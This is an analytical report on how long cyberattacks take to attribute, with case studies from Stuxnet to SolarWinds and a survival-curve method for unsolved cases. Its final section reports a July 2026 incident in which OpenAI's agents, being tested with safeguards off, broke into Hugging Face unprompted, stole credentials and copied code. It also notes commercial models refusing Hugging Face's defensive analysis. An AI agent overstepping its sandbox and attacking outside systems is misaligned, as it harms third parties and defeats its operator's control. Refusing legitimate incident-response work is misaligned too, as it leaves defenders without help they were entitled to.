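Public attributions of Stuxnet relied on people who claimed to know who was responsible. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, blamed unspecified "Westerners" and said his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm. In January 2011 the *New York Times* pointed to the United States and Israel, citing confidential sources. Some of them described tests of the worm at Dimona, an Israeli nuclear site. RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011) discusses that report. Sanger published a much fuller account on 1 June 2012, almost two years after the worm was discovered, and the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith accepted its attribution as credible the same day. The *Washington Post* published a similar story, also citing officials.

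The officials' account differs from the inspectors' data on at least one point. The officials told Sanger that a new version of the worm brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the rest of the world had detected the worm. The data show a loss of about that size roughly half a year earlier. There may have been two such losses, or the officials may have had the order of events wrong. Neither explanation gives much reason to doubt who built the worm, but the discrepancy shows how little of the story outsiders can check.

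The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged Stuxnet. According to Sanger, President Obama worried that other countries, terrorists or hackers would use an American admission to justify their own attacks. Governments that stay silent about an attack are usually victims or allies of victims, but these two had known who was responsible from the beginning because they had created Stuxnet.

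When Obama's advisers told him that Stuxnet had escaped, even they were not sure who was responsible. One thought the Israelis had changed the code but could not say whether Americans had taken part. Vice President Biden blamed the Israelis. Sanger found it unclear who had made the mistake. Companies far from Iran then spent millions of dollars cleaning their computers, as *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* notes, and no one had ordered that harm. An operator whose AI agent went beyond its task could be in a similar position, knowing that it had started the agent but perhaps not why the agent acted as it did.

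### NotPetya and the ransom nobody could pay

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya locked computers in Ukraine and then around the world, and displayed a demand for payment in bitcoin. It resembled Petya, a ransomware program that had circulated since 2016. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files, and criminals then sell the victim the key. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine.

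The preparations had gone unnoticed for longer. ESET found in early July that the attackers had hidden a back door in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses use for their taxes. The first of these updates came out on 14 April, 74 days before the files disappeared. The attackers could have been reading some companies' data all that time, but there was no visible damage to prompt an investigation.

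The ransom message suggested that the attackers were criminals who wanted money, but specialists stopped believing this within about a day. On 28 June, researchers at the security companies Kaspersky and Comae separately described NotPetya as a wiper, a program for destroying data. Kaspersky based its argument on the code that NotPetya displayed for each victim to send to the attackers. In working ransomware, the criminals need this code to find the right key. NotPetya generated it at random, so even its authors could not have used it to unlock anything. The attackers had also given all their victims a single email address, which the provider blocked on the first day.

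Incompetent criminals might have made both mistakes, but the people who wrote NotPetya were evidently good programmers, because it spread through large company networks extremely fast. They also released it through Ukrainian tax software on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, an odd choice for anyone trying to maximise ransom payments. Together, these facts are strong evidence that they meant to destroy data and mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine, but they do not establish who was responsible.

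### From a quick accusation to a joint one

Ukraine's security service publicly blamed Russian intelligence for NotPetya on 1 July, four days after the attack. By then ESET had connected NotPetya with a group that had attacked Ukrainian targets before. The accusation appears to have been right. But Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014 and would probably have blamed Russia for almost any large attack, so other governments had good reason to investigate for themselves.

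American intelligence took up to five months to attribute NotPetya. On 12 January 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded with high confidence, in classified reports from the previous November, that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had created the malware. The public learned this from a leak, a month before any American official confirmed it.

Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House did so hours later. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark joined them (Segal 2018, *Cyber Week in Review*). Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack* reports that the American announcement followed "months" of due diligence. If the *Post* was right about November, the United States reached its conclusion 11 to 15 weeks before announcing it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of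 that time was spent checking the evidence and how much was spent persuading allies to join the announcement.

Governments have reasons to wait for allies before attributing an attack. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* suggests that a joint accusation shows the accused that several governments see the same threat, and can help prepare a joint response. The Internet Governance Project, a university research group that studied 82 incidents, saw NotPetya as an example of allied governments coordinating an attribution, but asked whether countries outside that small group would accept the result. The White House gave those countries little basis for judging it, since its statement was only a few sentences long and contained no technical evidence.

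The White House also promised "international consequences". When Government Executive asked what these would be, an official declined to "forecast our moves" (*White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). A month later, the US Treasury announced sanctions against the GRU, citing NotPetya among other attacks. Attacks on Ukraine continued, so publicly blaming Russia does not seem to have deterred it much.

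On 19 October 2020, the US Justice Department announced charges against six officers of GRU Unit 74455 and described which of them had worked on NotPetya. This was over three years after the attack and just over two years and eight months after the joint accusation. People who had not trusted the governments in 2018 now had, for the first time, an official account that named individuals and described specific acts. But the men were presumably in Russia, and a court is unlikely to test the evidence unless one of them travels to a country that would arrest him.

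### The insurance dispute

For some of NotPetya's victims, insurance payouts depended on who had written it. Mondelez, an American food company, had a policy from Zurich that covered damage from malicious code but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace as well as in war. In June 2018, less than four months after the joint accusation, Zurich cited that exclusion and refused the company's NotPetya claim. Mondelez sued for about $100 million.

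The drug company Merck had a larger dispute of the same kind, over losses of $1.4 billion. Its insurers had to show that a state was behind the attack, but the governments that said so had kept their best evidence secret. An accusation that is good enough for a diplomatic protest may therefore be of limited use to an insurer in a civil court.

The New Jersey courts eventually ruled for Merck without requiring it to show that Russia was not responsible. A judge ruled in December 2021 that the exclusion did not apply, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some involvement of military action. A cyberattack on a company that made accounting software was not enough, even if a government had carried it out for hostile reasons. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in 2022, and Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after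 the attack.

Insurers have since tried to write attribution into their contracts. In August 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their cyber policies and to set out how the parties would establish that a state was responsible. Under model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, attribution depends mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on its own reasonable inference.

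This gives insurers a financial interest in early, confident accusations against states, and gives insured companies an interest in doubting them. An insurer could save money if a government mistakenly blamed a state for an AI attack that nobody directed.

### SolarWinds and a back door in an update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion lets organisations monitor their computer networks. Intruders had entered the company's systems by September 2019. They added a back door to Orion, and from 26 March 2020 customers installed it with an ordinary update. About 18,000 customers were affected, according to the *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with three other US agencies. The intruders exploited the back door at far fewer organisations, including several US government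 agencies.

For 262 days, nobody understood what was happening. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The back door did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, and its traffic looked like Orion's own. The intruders wanted information and, unlike the NotPetya attackers, had no reason to break anything.

*Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed in late May 2020 odd traffic from a server running Orion, and had called in outside investigators. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find one. So the delay arose partly because people saw signs of the attack without recognising it, much as Oregon's health officials had noticed an outbreak without recognising a crime.

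The security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, uncovered the campaign because the intruders had broken into FireEye too. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's account. FireEye announced its own breach on 8 December 2020 and revealed on 13 December that the attackers were using Orion. The next day, CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected software. In a statement of 16 December, the agencies said they had become aware of the campaign only "over the course of the past several days" (reproduced in Marañon 2020, *Document*).

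### The suggestion that it was China

The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, on the day FireEye published its findings. FireEye did not name a country. On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in a radio interview that the attackers were pretty clearly Russian.

The following day President Trump wrote on Twitter that it might have been China. He gave no evidence and complained that the press always blamed Russia. The Associated Press, citing one official, reported that the White House had been ready to issue a statement on 18 December calling Russia the main actor, but that staff were told at the last minute not to. Attorney General William Barr said on 21 December that it certainly appeared to be the Russians.

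In a joint statement on 5 January 2021, 23 days after FireEye's findings, the agencies wrote that an attacker "likely Russian in origin" was responsible for most or all of the compromises. The Moscow Times' *Russia 'Likely' Behind SolarWinds Hack* (2021) pointed out that this attribution contradicted the president. The statement, which did not mention China, nevertheless opens with the words "On behalf of President Trump", in a sentence about the task force his security staff had set up.

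There is little evidence that the suggestion did lasting harm. Technicians were already disconnecting Orion, which they could do without knowing who was responsible. The United States did not retaliate against China. If the Associated Press's source was right, the White House delayed an official statement by 18 days, but nobody has shown that the president's view of China was the reason. The suggestion could have done more harm if the attack had demanded an immediate military or economic response, or if the president's officials had been less willing to contradict him.

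Reuters reported in February 2021 that suspected Chinese hackers had used a separate flaw in SolarWinds software to enter a US government payroll agency. This was a different operation from the poisoned update, but both were "SolarWinds hacks", and someone who wanted to believe the president could have taken the report as proof. The agencies had wisely written "most or all", which allowed for other attackers.

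### From Russia to a particular Russian service

The January statement had named Russia but no specific agency. On 15 April 2021 the new Biden administration named the SVR and said that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgment. It imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats the same day. Britain also blamed the SVR. The SVR's director said he was flattered by the accusation but denied responsibility.

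The attribution to "the SVR, with high confidence" was both more specific and more certain than the earlier "likely Russian". On 11 January, Kaspersky had reported similarities between the SolarWinds back door and Kazuar, a program that analysts associate with a different Russian group, which Estonian intelligence has tied to the FSB. Kaspersky listed several possible explanations, including shared developers, borrowed ideas and a false flag. An analyst with only the code might have correctly blamed Russia but named the FSB instead of the SVR.

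Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement* reported in January that some experts had suspected the SVR all along. American officials have not disclosed when they became sure. President Biden ordered an intelligence review the day after taking office, and his administration evidently wanted to announce the name and the punishment together. The 100 days between the January and April announcements were therefore due partly to investigation and partly to politics, in unknown proportions.

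### The delays compared

The three delays before discovery differ mainly because the attackers had different aims. NotPetya was a wiper, so its damage was obvious as soon as it ran. Stuxnet's makers needed their victims to blame faulty parts, and the SVR needed the SolarWinds breach to go unnoticed. These attacks are a poor guide to typical delays because they were unusually important, and governments and companies put far more effort into investigating them than they would for most attacks.

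The table dates NotPetya from the day it destroyed files and SolarWinds from the day customers could download the compromised update, although in both cases the attackers had broken into a software company earlier. It dates Stuxnet from 2008, based on Sanger's account. Counting from the June 2009 infections that Symantec could document would make the first delay about a year.

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
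|---|---|---|---|
| Start to discovery | About 2 years (2008 to June 2010) | None | 262 days |
| Discovery to private identification | Unknown for Iran | Up to 5 months (by November 2017) | At most 5 days for Russia; unknown for the SVR |
| Private identification to formal public naming | The authors have never admitted it | 11 to 15 weeks | At least 18 days for Russia; unknown for the SVR |
| Start to public naming | About 4 years, by the press | 233 days, by governments; Ukraine took 4 | 285 days for Russia; 385 for the SVR |
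| Start to later confirmation | No official confirmation | 1,210 days to the announcement of charges; no trial | No trial |

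## How long attribution usually takes and how often the first suspect is wrong

To study cyberattacks more ordinary than Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds, researchers have compiled lists of dozens or hundreds of cases and recorded who blamed whom. These lists suggest that public attribution usually comes within a few months, but that figure excludes unsolved attacks and includes wrong attributions. Deliberate outbreaks of disease are too rare for meaningful averages.

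### What the collections of cases show

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project based at Heidelberg University, tracks cyberattacks with political implications. Its *Attribution Tracker* covers attributions recorded since 2022. Most came within four months of the start of the attack, but some took 50 months or longer.

These delays include the time before anyone noticed the attack and any time a government spent keeping quiet. EuRepoC also counts every attribution separately, whether it came from a security company, an official, a court filing or the attacker. NotPetya, for example, would count several times, with delays ranging from four days to more than three years. So even if most attributions come within four months, most attacks may not have been attributed by then.

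Attribution seems to be getting faster. *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp) reports that the average delay for attacks on targets in the European Union has fallen continuously since 2020. Governments and security companies now publish their findings at closer to the same time, which suggests that they are cooperating more. But some of the improvement comes from attackers who name themselves, so no investigation is needed. Ransomware gangs advertise their break-ins to put pressure on victims, and pro-Russian activists boast about briefly knocking government websites offline. Probably nobody would claim an AI attack that no person ordered, so the recent averages are a poor guide to how long it would take to trace one.

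Part of the improvement could also be an artifact of grouping attacks by the year they began. By the end of 2024, an attack from that January could have been attributed after twelve months at most, while one from 2018 could have been attributed after as long as six or seven years. The average delay will therefore tend to be shorter for more recent years even if investigators have not become any quicker.

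The share of attacks that anyone attributes at all is harder to estimate. The Internet Governance Project took its 82 incidents, from 2016 to early 2018, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker*, which lists attacks with suspected state sponsors. Of these, 70 (85 percent) had been publicly attributed, 48 by companies and news organisations alone, 15 by governments alone, and seven by both. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found similar proportions in the same tracker for January 2015 to March 2020, with private organisations alone making 65 percent of the attributions.

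The 85 percent figure is probably too high for cyberattacks in general. An attack usually gets onto a list of state-sponsored operations because somebody already suspects a state, so the list leaves out many attacks that have no suspect. Some of the 70 attributions also named only a hacking group, and the name may be just an analyst's label for a set of tools and habits.

Criminal attacks are attributed less often. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, counted 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025. A gang was publicly identified in 23 of them (56 percent), but the country it worked from usually remained unknown. Even when a gang claims an attack, it may be unclear who was responsible. In September 2025, an attack on Collins Aerospace software disrupted at least seven major European airports. A gang called Everest said it had broken in and stolen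 passenger data but denied deploying ransomware, and a second intruder may have been in the same systems.

EuRepoC's own publications conflict on the overall share of incidents that are attributed. According to the tracker's website, the vast majority eventually are, while Bendiek and colleagues write that most are not. The difference may arise because the 2025 study covers recent attacks on EU countries, and investigators had little time to solve the latest ones before the researchers took their data in February 2026.

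*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* is the main comparison of official accusations, covering 164 made by four governments against other states. The United States made 109 of them, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6, so any average of official delays would mostly describe American practice. The paper covers only accusations, so it cannot show how many attacks never led to one.

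All these lists also miss attacks that victims have not discovered or reported. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) gives the example of Uber, which lost data on 57 million people in October 2016. The public learned of the loss in November 2017. The paper reports no relation between the size of a breach and how long it took to appear in a database, so the missing attacks may include large ones.

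### Ten attacks, four of them unsolved

An average attribution delay can only include attacks that someone has attributed, so it leaves out some of the slowest cases. Suppose investigators have attributed six of ten attacks, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 months. The other four began 6, 12, 30 and 36 months ago and are still unattributed.

The six solved attacks took an average of 7 months to attribute, and four of those took four months or less. If investigators solved the four unsolved attacks tomorrow, the average for all ten would be 12.6 months. The true average is probably higher, because they are unlikely to solve all four that soon.

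Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how long patients live after a diagnosis and some are still alive. They use a survival curve, which here would show the share of attacks still unsolved at each age. Each time investigators solve an attack, the researcher counts how many attacks were unsolved and under observation at that age, and lowers the share in proportion. The attack that began six months ago counts as unsolved for six months and then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows yet whether investigators will solve it in the seventh.

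| Months since the attack began | Unsolved attacks under observation | Solved at that age | Share still unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 32% |

At eight months, investigators solved one of the five attacks under observation, so the share of attacks still unsolved falls by a fifth, from 60 to 48 percent. This is the first time the share drops below half, so the median delay is 8 months, compared with 3.5 months for the solved attacks alone. About a third of the attacks remain unsolved after two years.

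The method assumes that recent unsolved attacks will turn out much like the older ones, and that the attributions are correct. If the attribution at two months blamed an innocent government, and investigators found the real attacker only after 20 months, correcting that one case would mean the curve does not drop below half until month 20.

EuRepoC's four-month figure, like the 7-month average in the example, covers only attacks that were eventually attributed. Most of those attributions came within four months, but it could easily be false that most attacks are attributed that quickly. If investigators eventually attribute 85 percent of attacks, and 51 percent of those attributions come within four months, then they attribute 43 percent of all attacks in that time. If they eventually attribute only 56 percent, as with the ransomware attacks, the figure is 29 percent. These results are not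 estimates, because they combine numbers from different lists and EuRepoC's "majority" could be well above 51 percent.

### How much of the delay is chosen

Governments sometimes wait to name an attacker they have already identified, as the United States apparently did after NotPetya. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* contains a framework for deciding whether and when to make an accusation, starting with the government's goals. A government may want to deter the attacker, force them to rebuild their tools, establish that a kind of attack is unacceptable, warn other potential victims, draw allies together, or show that its intelligence agencies are competent.

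Egloff and Smeets group the considerations that make an accusation easier or harder under four headings. The first is intelligence, where a government weighs how sure its analysts are against what the accusation would reveal. The second is severity, which covers what the attack did and whether the government's own spies do similar things. The third is geopolitics, which covers relations with the accused and other upcoming events. For example, the United States unsealed its charges against the five Chinese officers during preparations for a summit with China, and doing so moved cybersecurity up the agenda. The fourth covers what the government can do after the accusation, such as imposing sanctions, and how long its allies need to prepare to join in.

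In one unusual case, the date of private identification is known. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four men from Russia's GRU in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The Dutch government expelled the men but did not tell the public until 4 October, 174 days later. Nearly all of that delay was deliberate. The government used the time to help Britain and the United States persuade other countries to respond publicly, and by the day after the announcement, seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some form. The wait did little harm, because the Dutch had already stopped the attack and no leak forced them to announce it sooner.

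In *Time*, a chapter on how long attribution takes, Clement Guitton argues that in matters of national security, the number of days matters less than whether the moment is politically right. He concludes that it makes little sense to talk about reducing the time, contrary to the usual assumption that attribution is too slow and that better forensics would help.

In *Strategic Publicity*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis on US government attributions from 2010 to 2020, Lee (2021) found that relations with the accused country, American domestic politics and earlier accusations by private companies had no systematic effect on timing. If Guitton is right, one might have expected diplomacy or domestic politics to matter. Two case studies suggested that the timing depended instead on how the particular agency was organised.

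Politics does affect the timing in some cases. Jon Bateman, in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), cites a finding that the United States charged a group of Iranian hackers in March 2016 largely because big banks were demanding a public response to attacks on their websites. Such pressures may speed up some attributions and delay others, so their effects could cancel out across many cases. Lee's result is therefore evidence against a general rule that politics sets the date. It doesn't contradict Guitton's more modest point that the date often doesn't depend on forensics, because administrative steps can also cause delays, as when an agency takes months to clear a press release.

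The GRU broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, but Estonia did not say so publicly until September 2024, in its first official accusation against another state. Bund and colleagues suggest that officials needed time to work out a new procedure and to combine the accusation with legal measures. Estonian prosecutors announced arrest warrants on the day of the accusation, and the United States unsealed related charges. Nobody outside the Estonian government knows how much of the nearly four-year delay came after it was sure who was responsible.

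The framework in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* is harder to test because Egloff and Smeets offer it as an aid to decisions, not a prediction, so almost any delay is compatible with it. In the EU between 2022 and 2024, governments responded most often to the most severe attacks, but the response rate did not rise steadily with severity. They responded publicly to 33.3 percent of attacks in EuRepoC's highest intensity category, to 19.4 and 25.5 percent in the two lowest, and less often still to those in between. Minor attacks that take down a public website may draw a response because everyone can see them and officials want to reassure people.

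Another way to estimate how much of the delay is deliberate is to compare governments with companies, which have no diplomats to consult. Eichensehr's *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* finds that private attributions tend to be faster. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the hack of the Democratic National Committee on 15 June 2016, 114 days before the US government did. Britain, Australia and New Zealand did so only in October 2018. The gap is an imprecise measure of deliberate delay because a government may spend some of it checking the company's work. The US government has also reportedly supplied companies with information for their reports, so officials may have influenced the timing of some "private" attributions too.

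Governments make most official attributions alone, so coordination with allies cannot explain most official delays. EuRepoC describes joint statements as exceptionally rare. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* finds that governments increasingly coordinate, but this is consistent with few joint statements because the paper also counts cases where one government endorses another's accusation afterwards.

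The effect of a deliberate delay in attribution depends on the response. EU governments made 27.5 percent of their political responses without any earlier public attribution, but all four sanctions packages that the EU had adopted by 2024 relied on accusations that member states or other countries had already made in public. Where the government already knows the culprit, faster forensics would not bring such sanctions forward. But Guitton's argument is much less convincing when officials do not know who is attacking and must make a decision that week, as officials in Washington did in February 1998.

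### First suspicions that proved wrong

Researchers often cite five attacks as warnings about hasty attribution, though two of them do not really fit. All five became well known because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often first suspicions are mistaken.

In the 1998 incident known as Solar Sunrise, intruders entered unclassified US military computers while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Many military officials suspected Iraq, and John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, warned President Clinton that it might be responsible. Hamre also publicly called the intrusions the most organised and systematic the Pentagon had seen.

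The FBI traced the connections to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and searched their homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the intrusions began. In March the Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been coaching them. The three had used a well-known flaw in the computers' operating system. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, and the Pentagon responded mainly by watching its networks more closely.

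The suspicion was reasonable given the evidence. Iraq had a motive, the timing fitted, and an address in the region seemed to confirm it. But the teenagers were only routing their attack through the machine at that address, and they would have done the same without a crisis. If an AI agent broke into military computers during a crisis, the attack could just as easily be mistaken for the other side's work, even if nobody had planted false evidence.

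On 8 April 2015, attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages on its social media accounts as the "Cyber Caliphate", supposedly a group of Islamic State supporters. Three months earlier, jihadists had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation.

By June, French investigators were looking at a Russian group instead. FireEye analysts had noticed that the Cyber Caliphate's website used the same block of internet addresses as the Russian group's known machines. Derian-Toth and colleagues count the attack as a false flag, and the Council on Foreign Relations uses it to illustrate how long reliable information takes to emerge. The French government officially blamed the GRU in April 2025, ten years after the attack.

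The mistake seems to have had little effect on French policy towards Islamic State, which France was already bombing in Iraq. It probably helped Russia more, since for two months hardly anyone asked about Russian involvement. A database can also understate the delay in a case like this, because a researcher who accepted the attackers' own claim would record an attribution on the first day.

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi and ticketing systems. Technicians restored most services by the next morning. The organisers confirmed the attack but declined to name a suspect.

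Private analysts published their guesses. Some found code that resembled programs from Chinese groups, and others saw similarities with Lazarus, a group that the United States ties to North Korea. The strongest clue pointing to Lazarus was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. It exactly matched the record in an older Lazarus program. In March, researchers at Kaspersky showed that the record was forged. It listed older tools than the ones that had produced the code, so someone must have copied it from the Lazarus program.

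American intelligence officials had already told the *Washington Post* in late February that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. Prosecutors charged individual GRU officers on 19 October 2020, in the same indictment that covered NotPetya. Even so, Derian-Toth and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear whether the attack had come from North Korea or Russia, so the false flag was apparently still causing confusion after the charges.

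No government retaliated against North Korea. An official accusation in the first week could have done real damage, because North Korea had sent the sister of its leader, Kim Jong Un, to the ceremony and the two Koreas were cautiously starting to talk. The organisers' silence frustrated journalists, but it was probably the best available response.

Starting on the American Independence Day weekend in 2009, someone flooded government and business websites in the United States and South Korea with traffic. Within days, South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that it suspected North Korea or its sympathisers. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, called for a show of strength against North Korea, perhaps a retaliatory cyberattack or more sanctions. Then a Vietnamese security company traced a server controlling the attack to Britain, which made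 the accusation look wrong.

The attribution to North Korea was probably correct. Security companies later linked the attack programs to other attacks on South Korea, and eventually to Lazarus. People who cite the case as a misattribution point to a server in Britain, but a server's location shows only where an attacker rented or hijacked a machine, not who the attacker was. The same was true of the address in the Emirates in 1998. Hoekstra was still wrong to call for retaliation based on what was publicly known at the time.

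**Mirai and Dyn, 2016.** On 21 October 2016, an army of hijacked cameras and home routers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and millions of Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix. The attackers used Mirai, a program whose creators had published its code three weeks earlier. With a presidential election 18 days away, some commentators suspected Russia. Four days after the attack, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said it appeared to be the work of a non-state actor. In December 2020, a person who had been a minor at the time of the attack pleaded guilty to taking part in it. The attackers had wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline.

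American officials were therefore right from the start about the type of attacker, although it took more than four years to get a conviction. The attackers do not seem to have intended most of the disruption they caused, so the attack is at most an example of how easily people mistakenly infer a large purpose from a large effect.

### The missing error rate

Official accusations seem to have a better record than first suspicions. In the collection by Levite and colleagues, Bateman looked at a decade of US government accusations against foreign states and found none that later proved wrong. In nearly all cases, officials' public statements seemed to match what the intelligence agencies believed. He found partial exceptions under President Trump, whose officials denied that Russia was supporting his re-election although analysts had concluded that it was.

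This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people outside the government would need good evidence about the real attacker to prove an accusation wrong, and the government usually keeps its own evidence secret. Accused states deny responsibility whether or not they are guilty. A perfect false flag would appear in every dataset as a correct attribution. Derian-Toth and colleagues think false flags are rare, but acknowledge that it is hard to know how many have succeeded.

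Official accusations also tend to come late, after companies and other agencies have had months to find mistakes. The good record of these accusations is therefore little reason to trust a suspect named in the first week. Early errors can be short-lived, as in Solar Sunrise, or last for years, as in the case of Steven Hatfill. The collections described above do not report how often early errors happen.

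EuRepoC may already have the data for a first estimate of how often the first suspect is wrong. Its tracker includes every attribution of an attack, while a separate dashboard uses only the "settled" attribution that the project's researchers accept. Comparing the earliest attribution of each attack with the settled one would show how often the first named suspect was later replaced. This would miss suspicions that officials never voiced in public, and it would count an innocent party as guilty wherever the settled attribution is wrong.

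## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, took passwords and access keys, and copied some of its private code. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, but it did not find out what they had done until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

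The agents were taking ExploitGym, a standard test of whether an AI model can find flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects the intruders and stops them | Does not notice |
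| 16 July | Discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | Does not connect the attack with its own tests |
| 17 July | Still does not know who attacked it | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Still does not know | Gets an alert about strange activity in its own network |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Asks Hugging Face to cancel credentials that its agents had taken |
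| 21 July | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Publicly admits that its models were responsible |

The two companies took nine days from 11 July to identify the attacker, and OpenAI told the public a day later. The attribution delay is eleven days if counted from 9 July, the date of the earliest attacker activity in Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Either delay is short compared with the months it took to attribute the SolarWinds attack.

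### What Hugging Face believed

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, thought the weekend's attack was odd as soon as he looked at the records. "This guy is just looking at cybersecurity data sets," he remembers thinking, according to OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded*. He would have expected a human intruder to look for something to sell.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), to which hundreds of corporate security chiefs contributed, lists the odd behaviour that revealed the intruders as AI agents. They kept repeating steps that had already worked, probably because parallel copies had lost track of each other. They alternated between clever moves and malformed commands, and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent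 noise* reports that the agents also used Hugging Face's own machines in a roundabout way that no human would have chosen.

This was good evidence that the attacker was an AI system, but weak evidence of whose system it was. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model was behind the agents, but said it could have been either a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

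Both possibilities suggest a person who wanted to do something a normal commercial model would refuse. Neither describes a developer that had switched off its own model's safeguards for a test, although Hugging Face came close when it wrote that the agents seemed to run on software for security research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that Hugging Face had suspected an agent acting on its own. But "autonomous" is ambiguous, since a criminal could still have chosen the target, and most readers of the disclosure would probably have assumed that a criminal was involved.

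Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote after OpenAI's admission that Hugging Face had suspected a frontier laboratory (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but he said this only once he knew who was responsible, and the disclosure of 16 July does not mention the suspicion. The suspicion would also have left several companies as candidates. Hugging Face was right not to publish a guess, just as the organisers of the Pyeongchang Olympics were right not to name a suspect in 2018.

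As far as the press coverage shows, no innocent company or country came under public suspicion in those days, though there was mild suspicion of open-weight models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published while the attacker was still unknown, mentions that the Trump administration was then considering a ban on open-source models. If nobody had ever identified OpenAI's agents, supporters of a ban could have cited the attack as an example of what such models make possible.

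Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. After OpenAI's admission, the chipmaker Nvidia cited the case as an argument for open models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). The attacker's identity therefore mattered to a policy debate within a week, even though it made little difference to the technicians.

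### Stopping the attack before knowing who was behind it

By the time Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had closed the flaws, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did all this at least four days before it learned who had attacked it.

Not knowing who was behind the attack did create extra work for Hugging Face's staff. The agents had scattered harmless pieces of test code around the network that closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to iTnews, when staff could not tell whether they were looking at test code or a real rootkit, they rebuilt the system to be safe, eventually rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure. If OpenAI had told them on 13 July that the intruder was taking a security test, they might have recognised some of this code and left those machines alone.

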